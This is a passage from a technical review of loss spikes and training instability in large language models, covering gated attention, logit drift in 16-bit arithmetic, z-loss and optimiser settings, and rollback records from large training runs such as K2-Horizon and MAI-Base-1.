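Longer training narrowed the differences. On FineWeb, after 25 billion tokens at the same rate, perplexity was 18.35 with architecture warm-up, 20.28 with QK-norm and 32.44 with soft-capping. The loss gap between architecture warm-up and QK-norm had fallen from 0.69 to 0.10. The experiments did not include an ordinary model trained for just as long at a rate of 0.0004, so they show that the stable range is wider but not that the best loss is lower.

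One test used the standard learning rate and replaced learning-rate warm-up with architecture warm-up. The model converged about as well as with the ordinary recipe, and its loss was steadier. Temporarily removing half the layers therefore seems to do little harm, but at the standard rate it brought no clear gain in quality.

The failures of QK-norm are surprising, because Wortsman and colleagues had used it to train a model of similar size at a learning rate of 0.3, nearly forty times the rate at which it failed on OLMo-Mix. Their recipe had a longer warm-up, smaller batches and a z-loss on the output logits, among other differences. The range of learning rates that one study finds stable with QK-norm thus depends on the rest of the recipe and may not hold in another study.

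### Strict bounds on the whole network

The limits so far act on one part of the network. A Lipschitz bound limits how strongly the entire network can react to a change in its input. A network f has a bound of K if, for any two inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K·‖x − y‖

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced these bounds by limiting the norm of every weight matrix (the most it can stretch a vector) after each training step. They removed QK-norm, soft-capping and the usual normalisation layers, and changed the attention and residual connections so that they could calculate a bound. The altered network trained stably with the weight limits but diverged without them.

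They tested 145-million-parameter models against a highly tuned version of GPT-2. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Limit on each weight matrix | Bound on the network | Training tokens | Accuracy | Validation loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
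| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |
| None (tuned GPT-2) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |

At the same number of tokens, the tightest limit raised the loss by 1.77, and the looser limit of 8 raised it by 0.29. The model with a limit of 16 matched the tuned GPT-2 only after training on four times as many tokens. Newhouse and colleagues also removed components that had made the tuned model fast to train, which accounts for some of the drop in quality.

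A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful. Bounds grow this large because the possible stretching multiplies from layer to layer, even though real inputs come nowhere near the worst case. The largest activation in the model with this bound was only 160, about a thousandth of the largest in the tuned GPT-2. Limiting individual matrices therefore kept activations small, but a guarantee for the whole network either greatly reduced model quality or was meaningless.

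Strict bounds reduced quality less on an easier task. A 2-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare with a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger standard model. The larger model may have been poorly tuned, and it used a different optimiser.

### Gated attention

A limit can also come with a useful new component. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to the output of each attention head:

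Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the layer's input, W is a learned matrix and σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, so the gate can reduce any part of the output but not enlarge it. An ordinary attention layer has to spread 100% of its attention over the available tokens even when none is relevant, and many heads put the surplus on the first token. With a gate, a head can reduce its output instead. The share of attention on the first token fell from 47% to 5%, and the largest activation in each layer, averaged across layers, fell from 1,053 to 94.

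In a sparse model with 15 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, a drop of about 0.045 in loss. The gate added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A smaller gate, with one value per head and 1.6 million parameters, lowered it to 5.792. The gates slowed training by less than 2%.

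The clearest test of stability used dense models with 48 layers and 1.7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward layers of the gated versions to keep the parameter counts equal.

| Training tokens | Version | Peak learning rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | Ordinary | 0.004 | 7.421 |
| 400 billion | Ordinary | 0.008 | 9.195 |
| 400 billion | Extra normalisation of each block's output | 0.008 | 7.407 |
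| 400 billion | Gated | 0.004 | 7.288 |
| 400 billion | Gated | 0.008 | 7.325 |
| 1 trillion | Ordinary | 0.0053 | 7.363 |
| 1 trillion | Ordinary | 0.008 | Diverged |
| 1 trillion | Gated | 0.0053 | 7.101 |
| 1 trillion | Gated | 0.008 | 7.078 |

The extra normalisation made the higher learning rate usable, but its perplexity there was almost the same as the ordinary model's at the lower rate. The gate also widened the stable range, and it improved the best loss. With 1 trillion tokens, the best gated run beat the best ordinary run by 0.039 in loss. The gate had already produced 0.036 of that improvement at the lower rate, so the higher rate added very little.

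Qiu and colleagues say the higher learning rate noticeably improved the model further. Their benchmark scores support this claim better than their perplexities do. With 400 billion training tokens, doubling the gated model's learning rate raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 32.4% to 36.6%, while perplexity became slightly worse.

Smaller activations do not explain all of the gain either. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate in the 15-billion-parameter model to values between 0.5 and 1, the largest activations stayed high, at 892, but perplexity fell to 5.900. They attribute part of the benefit to the extra nonlinear step between two linear transformations, which lets the layer compute more complicated functions.

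The gain also appeared in a much longer run, though it was smaller. A 28-layer model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens had far fewer loss spikes with the gate, which also lowered its perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130, or about 0.008 in loss. Both versions used a learning rate tuned for the model without the gate, so the gated one might have improved further with a learning rate tuned for it.

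## Experiments on the output layer, optimiser settings and numerical precision

A language model's output logits can drift far from zero together without changing its predictions, provided the computer stores them exactly. Large training runs store them in 16 bits, where rounding can erase the differences between them. Chen and colleagues traced lasting rises in loss late in training to this process and compared several ways of stopping it. At their best learning rates, the main fixes produced models at least as good as one trained without a fix.

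### Why Adam makes the logits drift

The output layer has one row of weights for each vocabulary token. It multiplies each row by h, the vector that the rest of the network produces, to get that token's logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient for row i is

(pᵢ − yᵢ)·h

where pᵢ is the token's probability and yᵢ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the yᵢ, so the gradients of all the rows add up to zero.

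Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The gradients for their output rows are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 times h. Plain gradient descent moves the rows by amounts proportional to +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, so their average does not change. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size. If that made all three equally large, the rows would move by +1, −1 and −1, and their average would shift by −1/3. In a real vocabulary, typical gradient sizes differ greatly between common and rare tokens, and the shifts can build up over a run. Chen and colleagues saw more logit growth at higher learning rates and in longer runs.

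In exact arithmetic this drift is harmless, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as in a router. The gradient that flows back into the network doesn't change either, because the shift's contribution is multiplied by the sum of pᵢ − yᵢ, which is zero.

Subtracting the same number from every logit should leave the probabilities unchanged, but rounding can change them. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%. Subtracting 1,025 from both gives −1,025 and −1,024, but bfloat16 numbers of that size are 8 apart, so both logits round to −1,024 and each token gets 50%. Most softmax programs subtract the largest logit first to avoid overflow, but this can't restore the difference that rounding has already removed. The damage depends on how large the average logit is compared with the spread of the logits. An average of 1,000 does much more harm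 when the logits differ by 2 than when they differ by 500.

### Changing only the arithmetic

Chen and colleagues trained models of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All used QK-norm, which made attention logits an unlikely cause of failure. For the experiments on slow divergence, they switched off weight decay, which delays such divergence. They trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens each at seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, and several runs at higher rates diverged late.

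To test whether rounding was the cause, they trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and changed only the arithmetic of the output layer. The usual "mixed" setting keeps the weights in 32 bits but multiplies in 16. A lower-precision setting also keeps the output layer's weights and optimiser averages in 16 bits. The table shows how many of five runs diverged late.

| Output-layer arithmetic | Peak rate 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
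|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit throughout | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 32-bit | – | – | – | 0 |

The logits grew in the 32-bit runs too, but those runs stayed stable, so growth alone was not enough to cause failure. During the 16-bit runs, the team recomputed the logits in 32 bits from the same hidden vectors. The gap between the two versions grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

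A second rounding error may contribute. When a model is very confident, standard software can round the correct token's gradient to zero. With a loss function that avoids this, no run in the mixed setting failed within 16 billion tokens, although the logits kept growing. When training used 16-bit throughout, all five runs still failed, but later. Correcting the gradient therefore helps, but it cannot restore differences that rounding has already removed from the logits.

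The runs differed only in one layer's arithmetic, so they provide unusually direct evidence of a cause. It is less clear how often ordinary runs would fail in the same way. A peak learning rate of 0.1 is very high for AdamW, and most developers use weight decay. The runs were also very long for such small models, at about 570 tokens per parameter.

### Four fixes

**32-bit arithmetic** removes most of the rounding error and doesn't change the learning rule, so it has no obvious way to reduce model quality for the same number of training tokens. It does take more time and memory. If the output layer accounts for 2% of a model's arithmetic and 32-bit multiplication takes eight times as long, total computing time rises by 14%, and a run with a fixed time limit processes about 12% fewer tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 and the 131,072-token batches in these experiments, the logits for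 one batch take up 26 gigabytes in 32 bits, compared with 13 in 16 bits.

**The z-loss** keeps 16-bit multiplication and penalises the output logits in the same way that the router z-loss penalises router logits, typically with a smaller weight of 10⁻⁴. As with the router z-loss, the penalty can be avoided by shifting all the logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the model's predictions.

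**Centring** subtracts the average row from every row of the output layer after each step, so the average logit is always zero. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged because it subtracts the same number from every logit of a given prediction. Without weight decay, the gradients would also be unchanged in exact arithmetic, so any effect on the finished model has to come from smaller rounding errors.

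**SGD with momentum** replaces AdamW in the output layer only. It doesn't divide by gradient size, so the rows' updates still add up to zero and the average row doesn't move. It also needs less memory, because it stores one running average where AdamW stores two.

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed losses for another setting, in which the normalisation layers had no learned multipliers and sudden spikes were common. They tried seven learning rates from 0.1 to 0.3, then repeated the comparison at 0.15 with five seeds. These are the results for 404 million parameters:

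| Output-layer method | Lowest loss in the sweep | Highest rate without lasting failure | Loss at 0.15 (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.248 | 0.145 | 3.916 ± 0.278 |
| AdamW with z-loss | 3.161 | 0.21 | 3.214 ± 0.008 |
| AdamW with centring | 3.172 | 0.175 | 3.208 ± 0.004 |
| SGD, momentum 0.9 | 3.244 | 0.3 | 3.301 ± 0.003 |
| SGD, momentum 0.99 | 3.167 | 0.3 | 3.178 ± 0.002 |

In the larger model, z-loss, centring and SGD with momentum of 0.99 reached losses within 0.011 of each other at their best learning rates, which is too close to rank them from single runs. All three beat plain AdamW by about 0.08, but plain AdamW might have caught up at a learning rate below 0.1, the lowest rate tested. In the 162-million-parameter model, all four reached losses between 3.636 and 3.642. These experiments therefore show no drop in quality from the three fixes, and a possible gain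 in the larger model.

The fixes differed more in the highest learning rate they allowed. Centring failed at a learning rate of 0.21 in both model sizes. It controls only the average logit, so it cannot stop the logits from spreading apart or fix a problem elsewhere in the network. SGD with momentum was stable at every rate tested.

Ranking the methods by spikes would have given the wrong order. At a learning rate of 0.15, the 404-million-parameter runs with z-loss had a higher average spike score than those with plain AdamW (0.106% against 0.085%), but their average loss was 0.70 lower. Results from small models could also be misleading. Another method, which centred each token's update separately, had the lowest average loss at 162 million parameters (3.621), but its average at 404 million was 4.858 because some runs failed.

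### When SGD slows the output layer

SGD can reduce quality because, unlike Adam, it does not scale the gradients of common and rare tokens to similar sizes, so the rows for rare tokens learn slowly. Raising momentum from 0.9 to 0.99 partly compensates, because the momentum term can then build up to 100 times the size of a steady gradient instead of 10 times. In the five-seed comparison, that change lowered the larger model's loss by 0.12.

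With the output layer in 16-bit throughout, SGD kept the 28-million-parameter models stable, but their loss was noticeably higher than with z-loss or centring. The gap opened early in training, which suggests that the models learned slowly rather than failing late.

SGD's results are also partly due to averaging gradients over more steps. In the 96-billion-token experiments, Chen and colleagues gave AdamW the same tuning budget as SGD. A separate learning rate for the output layer helped only modestly, but raising AdamW's β₁ from 0.9 to 0.99 closed much of the gap in final loss. At the highest learning rate, 0.3, every AdamW version still failed, with or without z-loss or centring, while SGD stayed stable.

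SGD also did better in a single run of each method at 1.4 billion parameters, this time on training loss. The lowest loss came from using SGD in the output layer and Muon elsewhere. For a developer training at an ordinary learning rate, z-loss or centring is the smaller change, since neither requires retuning the output layer.

### Marin's tests of the z-loss

In the first test of the z-loss by Marin, an open project that trains language models, the penalty made no visible difference to loss or benchmark scores. *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* describes the 2025 runs, which trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens, with and without the penalty. The result was the same under both combinations of schedule and weight decay that the team tried.

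The z-loss penalty unexpectedly made the output matrix larger, while the learned multipliers in the normalisation layer just before it shrank. The logits depend on the product of the two, so a developer who monitors only the size of the output matrix could conclude that the z-loss is making matters worse.

Longer training changed the conclusion about the z-loss. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains the design of a sparse model with 535 billion parameters that finished training on 18 trillion tokens in November. In test runs well past the compute-optimal length, the loss diverged without the z-loss. Marin's optimiser, Hyperball, holds the size of the output matrix fixed, but the multipliers before it kept growing and the logits grew with them. The team kept the z-loss at a weight of 10⁻⁴. Chen and colleagues also cite Marin's leave-one-out tests from August 2026,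 which removed one feature at a time from smaller models, and describe the damage from removing the z-loss as substantial.

The two results are consistent if the z-loss guards against a slow drift that harms only some runs. The 2025 runs used weight decay and had about 30 tokens per parameter, only 1.5 times the compute-optimal ratio, so the drift may not have had time to do harm. An ablation of that length can show that the penalty barely reduces model quality, but not that a much longer run is safe without it.

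While preparing, Marin's team found two other faults that a lower learning rate could have hidden. The first came from using Hyperball on the input embeddings. This seemed to work well at the original learning rate, with gradient spikes of up to 6 times the median. When the team raised the embeddings' learning rate by a factor of 1.2, the largest spike was about 60 times the median, and at a factor of 1.4 it was about 700 times. Dial reports that taking the embeddings out of Hyperball solved the problem. The second fault was an error in a calculation split across several chips, which made the norm of the output matrix collapse. It occurred in about one step in 10,000 in about one run in ten. Correcting the code removed it, with no trade-off against quality.

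### Masking the tokens that spike

During a sudden spike, a few tokens can produce most of the rise in loss. Chen and colleagues tried masking such tokens in a 162-million-parameter model trained at a peak learning rate of 0.15. They compared each token's loss with those of the previous 256 steps and excluded extreme values. Masking only 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes, but the training loss then fell more slowly.

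The tokens that a model predicts worst are often the ones it can learn most from, which may explain the slower progress. These high-loss tokens were not bad data. In the most extreme case, the model had a loss of 610 when predicting "ery" after "Command" to form "Commandery". Replacing "Command" with a comma cut the loss on the same target to 12.7.

Skipping whole batches did not work either. The team dropped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored an earlier state of the optimiser, but the spikes came back later. In this setting, the tokens exposed a problem that was already in the weights or the optimiser's averages.

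Adding learned multipliers to the normalisation layers worked better than either. Across five pairs of runs with matching seeds, every run with the multipliers trained smoothly, while every run without them spiked. Zoph and colleagues had found that removing such multipliers made their sparse model more stable but greatly reduced its quality. The two studies used different optimisers and architectures and dealt with different failures, so the multipliers' effect on stability seems to depend on the rest of the training setup. The multipliers can also cause problems themselves, as Marin's runaway multipliers did.

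### β₂ and sudden gradients

With β₂ = 0.999, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps, compared with 20 at 0.95, so it adapts more slowly when gradients suddenly grow.

Suppose that a parameter's gradients have been close to zero for a long time and then a gradient g arrives. The two averages become m = (1 − β₁)g and v = (1 − β₂)g². The size of g cancels, and the first step is

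η·(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂)

With β₁ = 0.9, the largest possible first step is 0.45η at β₂ = 0.95 and 3.2η at β₂ = 0.999. Lowering β₂ to 0.95 cuts that step to a seventh without shortening ordinary steps as much.

The more stable setting, 0.95, also gave the better model in the 130-million-parameter setup of *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, where the loss was 3.112, compared with 3.145 at 0.999. The difference of 0.033 is larger than the range of about 0.02 across four seeds of the same model trained with clipped SGD.

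The gain may be smaller in long runs. These models trained for only 5,000 steps, including 500 of warm-up, so a memory of 1,000 steps covered a fifth of the run. Large gradients from the start of training would have stayed in the average for much of that time, keeping later updates small. In a run of a million steps, the same delay would hardly matter, although the protection against sudden large gradients would remain.

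### Two opposite results on ε

Besides preventing division by zero, Adam's constant ε shortens the steps of parameters whose gradients are very small. For a steady gradient of size s, the step is

η·s/(s + ε)

With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, a gradient of 10⁻⁶ produces 99% of a full step, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ produces half, and a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ produces 1%. With ε at 10⁻¹⁵, all three produce almost full steps.

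Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew. In their largest models at the highest learning rates, the typical gradient was approaching 10⁻⁸, so they expected ε to start blocking learning. When they tested this in a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss and prevented a collapse in gradient size, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge.

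Wang and colleagues got the opposite result for stability when they tested AdaGC. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ triggered loss spikes in their sparse ERNIE model. The spikes seem to have reduced quality, because global clipping trailed AdaGC by much more than it did with ε at 10⁻⁸.

Both results make sense if the models had small gradients for different reasons. When a whole layer's gradients are small but steady, they carry useful information, and a large ε wastes it. Other parameters get almost no gradient for a while and then a sudden one, as could happen in a sparse model to an expert that the router rarely chooses. The steps that follow these sudden gradients are the most likely to cause a spike, and a larger ε shrinks them. For example, if such a parameter's gradients have been near 10⁻¹² and one of 10⁻⁹ arrives, the first step with β₂ = 0.95 is about 0.45η if ε is 10⁻¹⁵, but only 0.01η if ε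 is 10⁻⁸.

This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither study varied ε in the other's type of model. It also doesn't explain the divergence at 10⁻⁶, which may have happened because some layers almost stopped learning while others kept updating at a very high rate.

The learning rate also matters, because 0.3 is far above what developers normally use. At a tuned rate of 0.003, the Adam model in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* had an effective learning rate, η/(√v + ε), that averaged between about 100 and 10,000 for most of training. √v was therefore very roughly 3×10⁻⁷ to 3×10⁻⁵, at least thirty times the usual ε, so lowering ε would change almost nothing for a typical parameter in that model. A developer can check whether the same is true of another model by measuring √v in each layer before changing ε.

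### Eight bits and fewer

Newer chips can do arithmetic in formats smaller than bfloat16. Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, tested formats in which a block of numbers shares one scale, so each number needs eight bits or fewer. They trained nearly a thousand small language models and saw sharp, unpredictable jumps in loss, especially in the runs that used the most compute.

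They traced much of the problem to the learned multipliers in normalisation layers, which tend to have similar values. In one common 8-bit format, the shared scale is a power of two, and the largest number that fits is 448. If the largest multiplier in a block is between 0.5 and 1, the scale multiplies every value in the block by 512. A multiplier of 0.95 then becomes 486, which is too large, so it is stored as 448 and read back as 0.875. Every multiplier between 0.875 and 1 also comes out as 0.875, and because these errors all go in the same direction, they bias the gradient instead of averaging out.

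Changing the number format partway through training could delay or prevent divergence in a small test network. In language models, some combinations that kept part of the calculation in higher precision performed about as well as full-precision training. As with the 32-bit output layer, the main drawback is speed, because the higher-precision parts lose some of the time that the smaller format saves. A comparison at equal tokens doesn't account for this slowdown, or for the main advantage of 8-bit training, which is that a faster run can process more tokens in the same time.

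## Records of large training runs

Developers usually train a flagship model only once. The record of that run can show what went wrong, what the team did about it and whether training finished, but there is no run without the fix to compare it with. Large runs are therefore weak evidence of how much a fix lowers model quality, though they are good evidence of how often training fails at full scale and how much compute a failure wastes.

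A few records contain partial comparisons because the team replayed the same stretch of training several times, trained two models on identical data, or first tested a change on smaller models.

Benchmark accuracy can also drop without a loss spike. At one point in the later training of a 3.7-billion-parameter model from the K2-Horizon family, accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 points on GSM8K. *K2-Horizon* reports no loss spike at that point, and both scores had recovered by the next evaluation.

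### OPT-175B, PaLM and GLM-130B

In 2022, the developers of three very large models mostly dealt with instability as it arose. Meta's team published a logbook of its OPT-175B run. When the loss diverged, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued at a lower learning rate. It also tightened gradient clipping early in the run. The two changes probably affected model quality differently, since a lower rate slows all learning while tighter clipping does little harm under Adam, but their effects can't be separated in a single run with several changes.

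When the loss of the largest PaLM model spiked, Google's team restarted training from a checkpoint shortly before the spike and skipped the batches around it. The team kept the same optimiser settings.

The GLM-130B team, led by a group at Tsinghua University, noticed that abnormal gradients in the embedding layer tended to come just before a training collapse, so they scaled that layer's gradients down by a constant factor. It's not entirely clear why this would work, because Adam largely cancels any constant reduction in a gradient, so the embeddings' own updates should hardly have changed. Global clipping may explain it. A large embedding gradient raises the norm of the whole model's gradient, which causes clipping to shrink every other layer's gradient too. Scaling the embedding gradient down prevents this.

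### K2-V2 and K2-Horizon

The most detailed recent records come from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose K2 models are unrelated to Kimi K2. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 12 trillion tokens. The learning rate peaked at 1.5×10⁻⁴ and then decayed on a cosine schedule. The great majority of the loss spikes came in the first 40% of training.

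The team let narrow loss spikes pass and rolled back training only for wide ones, which it had sometimes seen harm benchmark results. Its monitor triggered a restart when every loss in a recent window exceeded one threshold and the highest exceeded a second, larger one. The team also found in small models that a poor balance of weight decay, learning rate and batch size made spikes more frequent, so it tuned that balance before the main run.

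K2-V2 also had trouble when its learning rate fell too low. In a 257-million-parameter pilot, decaying the rate to zero gave a loss of 2.815, compared with 2.845 for a decay to 10% of the peak, so the team planned to decay to zero. But in the 70-billion-parameter run, the loss and the overall size of the parameters almost stopped changing once the rate fell below 1% of its peak, and the team held it at 1% instead. The team suspects that the updates had become too small for the number format. This is unconfirmed, because very small steps would slow training even in exact arithmetic.

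In K2-Horizon, released in November 2026, all models except the smallest held their peak learning rate until the end of pre-training. The developers then averaged the last few checkpoints and decayed the learning rate in the next stage of training. The flagship has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active per token, and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases. All the models used AdamW with β₂ = 0.95 and global clipping at 1.0.

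The table counts spikes in the training that led to the final model separately from spikes in the stretches the team discarded when it went back to a checkpoint. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints.

| Model | Steps | Peak learning rate | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B (cosine decay) | 600,000 | 8×10⁻⁴ | 65 | 2 | 3 |
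| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 4×10⁻⁴ | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 3×10⁻⁴ | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 1.5×10⁻⁴ | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B sparse | 1,100,000 | 4×10⁻⁴ | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B sparse, phase 1 | 210,000 | 1.4×10⁻⁴ | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B sparse, phase 2 | 240,000 | 1.4×10⁻⁴ | 71 | 38 | 11 |

Clipping affected only about 1.5% of the flagship model's training steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2. At those rates it can hardly have slowed ordinary learning, so it probably had almost no effect on the model's quality. Much instability remained, with 376 recorded spikes, although that total counts a spike again each time the run replayed the same steps. The team did not test a tighter clipping threshold.

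The gradient norm showed no measurable sign of a spike 11 to 100 steps beforehand. It rose in the last ten steps, but the developers think this rise may already be part of the spike.

Spikes also continued late in the run. The closest match to K2-V2 is the 32-billion-parameter model, which is also dense and had the same peak learning rate. Only 52% of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. The developers suggest that the constant learning rate is the reason. This is plausible, but the two models also differed in size, batch size and data.

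A constant learning rate may be worth the late spikes. A cosine schedule that ends near zero averages about half its peak rate, so holding the rate at its peak nearly doubles the sum of the learning rates. According to the fitted laws, that sum largely determines how much a model learns before the final decay. But the team did not train the same model under both schedules, so the record doesn't show whether the extra progress was worth the rollbacks.

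Phase 2 of the flagship run had fewer spikes and rollbacks than phase 1 at the same peak learning rate. Between the phases, the team changed the data mixture, discarded Adam's running averages and warmed up the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could the fact that the model was further along in training. The next stage was more stable still, with 12 spikes in the 57,000 steps that led to the final model, ten of them barely above the detection threshold. The learning rate was falling or low for most of that stage, but the data and the training sequence length had also changed.

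The smaller models provide a better comparison because the 3.7-billion-parameter model and the 36-billion-parameter sparse model saw the same batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate. The first had 226 spikes and the second had 33, so bad batches alone cannot explain the difference. The sparse model was the only one in the family with a gate on its attention output, which is consistent with Qiu and colleagues, who found that gated attention reduces spikes. But it also differed in several other ways, so the gate may not be the reason it had fewer spikes.

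The developers say another component, grouped normalisation, substantially improved stability. Ordinary normalisation of a vector with 4,096 entries lets a single entry reach 64. Splitting the vector into four groups and normalising each separately lowers that limit to 32. The 7-billion-parameter model used this setting and still needed 43 rollbacks.

### What a rollback costs

A rollback restores the parameters and the optimiser's averages from before the spike, and the run then repeats the lost steps. This does not restrain learning, but the repeated steps use compute that could otherwise have trained the model on more data.

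After most interruptions, the K2-Horizon team resumed from the latest checkpoint, which repeated at most 250 steps, or about 0.1% of a phase. Wide spikes required longer rollbacks. In one of them, the flagship's loss began to rise at step 84,114, climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and was still too high more than 400 steps later. The team went back to about step 82,000, which discarded some 2,550 steps, or 85 billion tokens. That is only 0.6% of the flagship's pre-training, but as much data as Li and colleagues used for each complete run in their comparison of ten clipping methods. The flagship's longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens.

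A rollback can also fail to prevent another spike. Near step 199,555, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Of ten attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked again within a few steps of it. The team then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the same point without a spike.

The trouble soon returned near step 200,520, where the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 let training continue past that point. If each of forty attempts ran for only 20 steps, they would have repeated 800 steps in total, while the rollback that worked repeated about 500. Each attempt also required restarting the job and reloading the model. Always resuming from the nearest checkpoint can therefore waste more compute than going further back once.

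These replays suggest that the saved state was part of the problem. A checkpoint from 38 steps before a spike contains almost the same weights and optimiser averages that led to the spike. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint gives small arithmetic differences more time to change the course of the run, but the run could still spike again because the training recipe is unchanged.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a rollback that also changes how the model trains. When the monitor detects a loss spike, the run goes back a short distance and switches on a method called Anticipatory Routing until the danger has passed. It uses routing choices computed and stored in advance, so the routers no longer update in step with the rest of the network. The developers report that separating the two updates made training considerably more stable. Using the method only after spikes should also limit any harm to the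 model, but they report no measurement of its effect on quality.

### Why skipping data may not help

Skipping batches makes sense if the data caused the spike. Some data does cause spikes, such as the long repeated sequences that the OLMo 2 team removed. But a batch can also set off a spike because the model or the optimiser was already in a fragile state, and skipping the batch doesn't fix that.

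PaLM's developers took the batches from around several spikes and trained on them from a different checkpoint, and the loss did not spike. The original spikes were therefore caused by the combination of those batches with a particular state of the model. This agrees with the experiment in which Chen and colleagues skipped whole batches and saw the spikes come back later.

Changing the order of the data does not reliably help either. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* reports that spikes appeared in its chemistry models under several random orderings and came earlier with smaller batches.

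One possible cause of loss spikes is an out-of-date running average of squared gradients in Adam. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) traced spikes in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, to this problem in the early layers. Skipping one batch does not bring the average up to date, so the next large gradient can cause another spike. In that study, spikes became more common as the models grew, and lowering β₂ reduced them.

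Skipping batches removes a small share of the training data. If each of the K2-Horizon flagship's 40 rollbacks had also skipped 300 batches, the model would have missed 12,000 of its 450,000 batches, or 2.7% of its data. A team can avoid most of that loss by returning the skipped data to later batches, as the Ling team did. The greater risk is that the skipped text is unusual and worth learning from. When Chen and colleagues masked only the tokens that spiked, the model learned more slowly.

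### A run with no interventions

Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 finished 30 trillion tokens of pre-training without a skipped batch, a manual change to its settings or a rollback to avoid a spike. It is a sparse model that uses 35 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the report on the reasoning model built from it, the loss spiked several times early on and recovered quickly each time. The spikes mainly affected code, which made up 55% of the training data, and coincided with a few experts receiving far too many tokens.

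To protect against instability, the model used QK-norm, global clipping at 1.0, and normalisation of both the input and the output of each block from the start. Its Adam settings, β₁ = 0.95 and β₂ = 0.925, also limited the effect of sudden large gradients more than usual. With these settings, the largest possible first step after a long period of very small gradients is about 0.18 times the learning rate, compared with 0.45 times at the common settings of 0.9 and 0.95.

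The developers also used 32-bit precision where rounding does the most damage: in the attention scores, router scores, output logits and the output layer's matrix multiplication. Much of the rest of the network ran in 8 bits. The output layer contains about 4% of the parameters that each token uses, so the team evidently considered the slower arithmetic there worthwhile. The record doesn't include a version of the run without the extra precision.

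Microsoft made early training steadier by starting the attention output at zero, and measured the effect. When an attention layer starts with random weights, it roughly averages all the earlier tokens. This makes the router's inputs similar for different tokens, so the router sends too many of them to the same experts. In one example, the change cut the busiest expert's load from almost four times an equal share to about 1.6 times.

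The team judged quality by training models of several sizes with and without a change, then calculating how much more compute the old recipe would need to reach the same loss. By this measure, the zero start improved the model. It is one of the few stabilising changes in these records whose effect on quality was tested. It places no lasting limit on what the network can learn, because the attention layers gradually begin to contribute during training.

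The same tests favoured dropout at a rate of 0.15, which Microsoft AI used throughout the network. This seems to contradict the finding of Liu and colleagues that dropout makes language models worse. Repetition may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues trained their models on the data only once, while Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on its code about 2.2 times and its mathematics 5.3 times on average, which gave it more opportunity to memorise. Microsoft describes the dropout as a regulariser and does not claim that it prevented spikes.

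Tests on smaller models also have limits. When Microsoft compared two mixtures of training data at small scale, the one with more science text did better on a science test. But when it trained models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens, the other mixture overtook it halfway through. A stabiliser's effect on quality could also change with scale, particularly if the failure it prevents appears only in large models or long runs.

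### Kimi K2 and QK-Clip

Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, according to its developers. They used the Muon optimiser with QK-Clip, which shrinks an attention head's query and key weights whenever its largest logit exceeds a threshold. They also compared small models with and without QK-Clip, using a stricter threshold than in the main run, and found a negligible effect on the loss.

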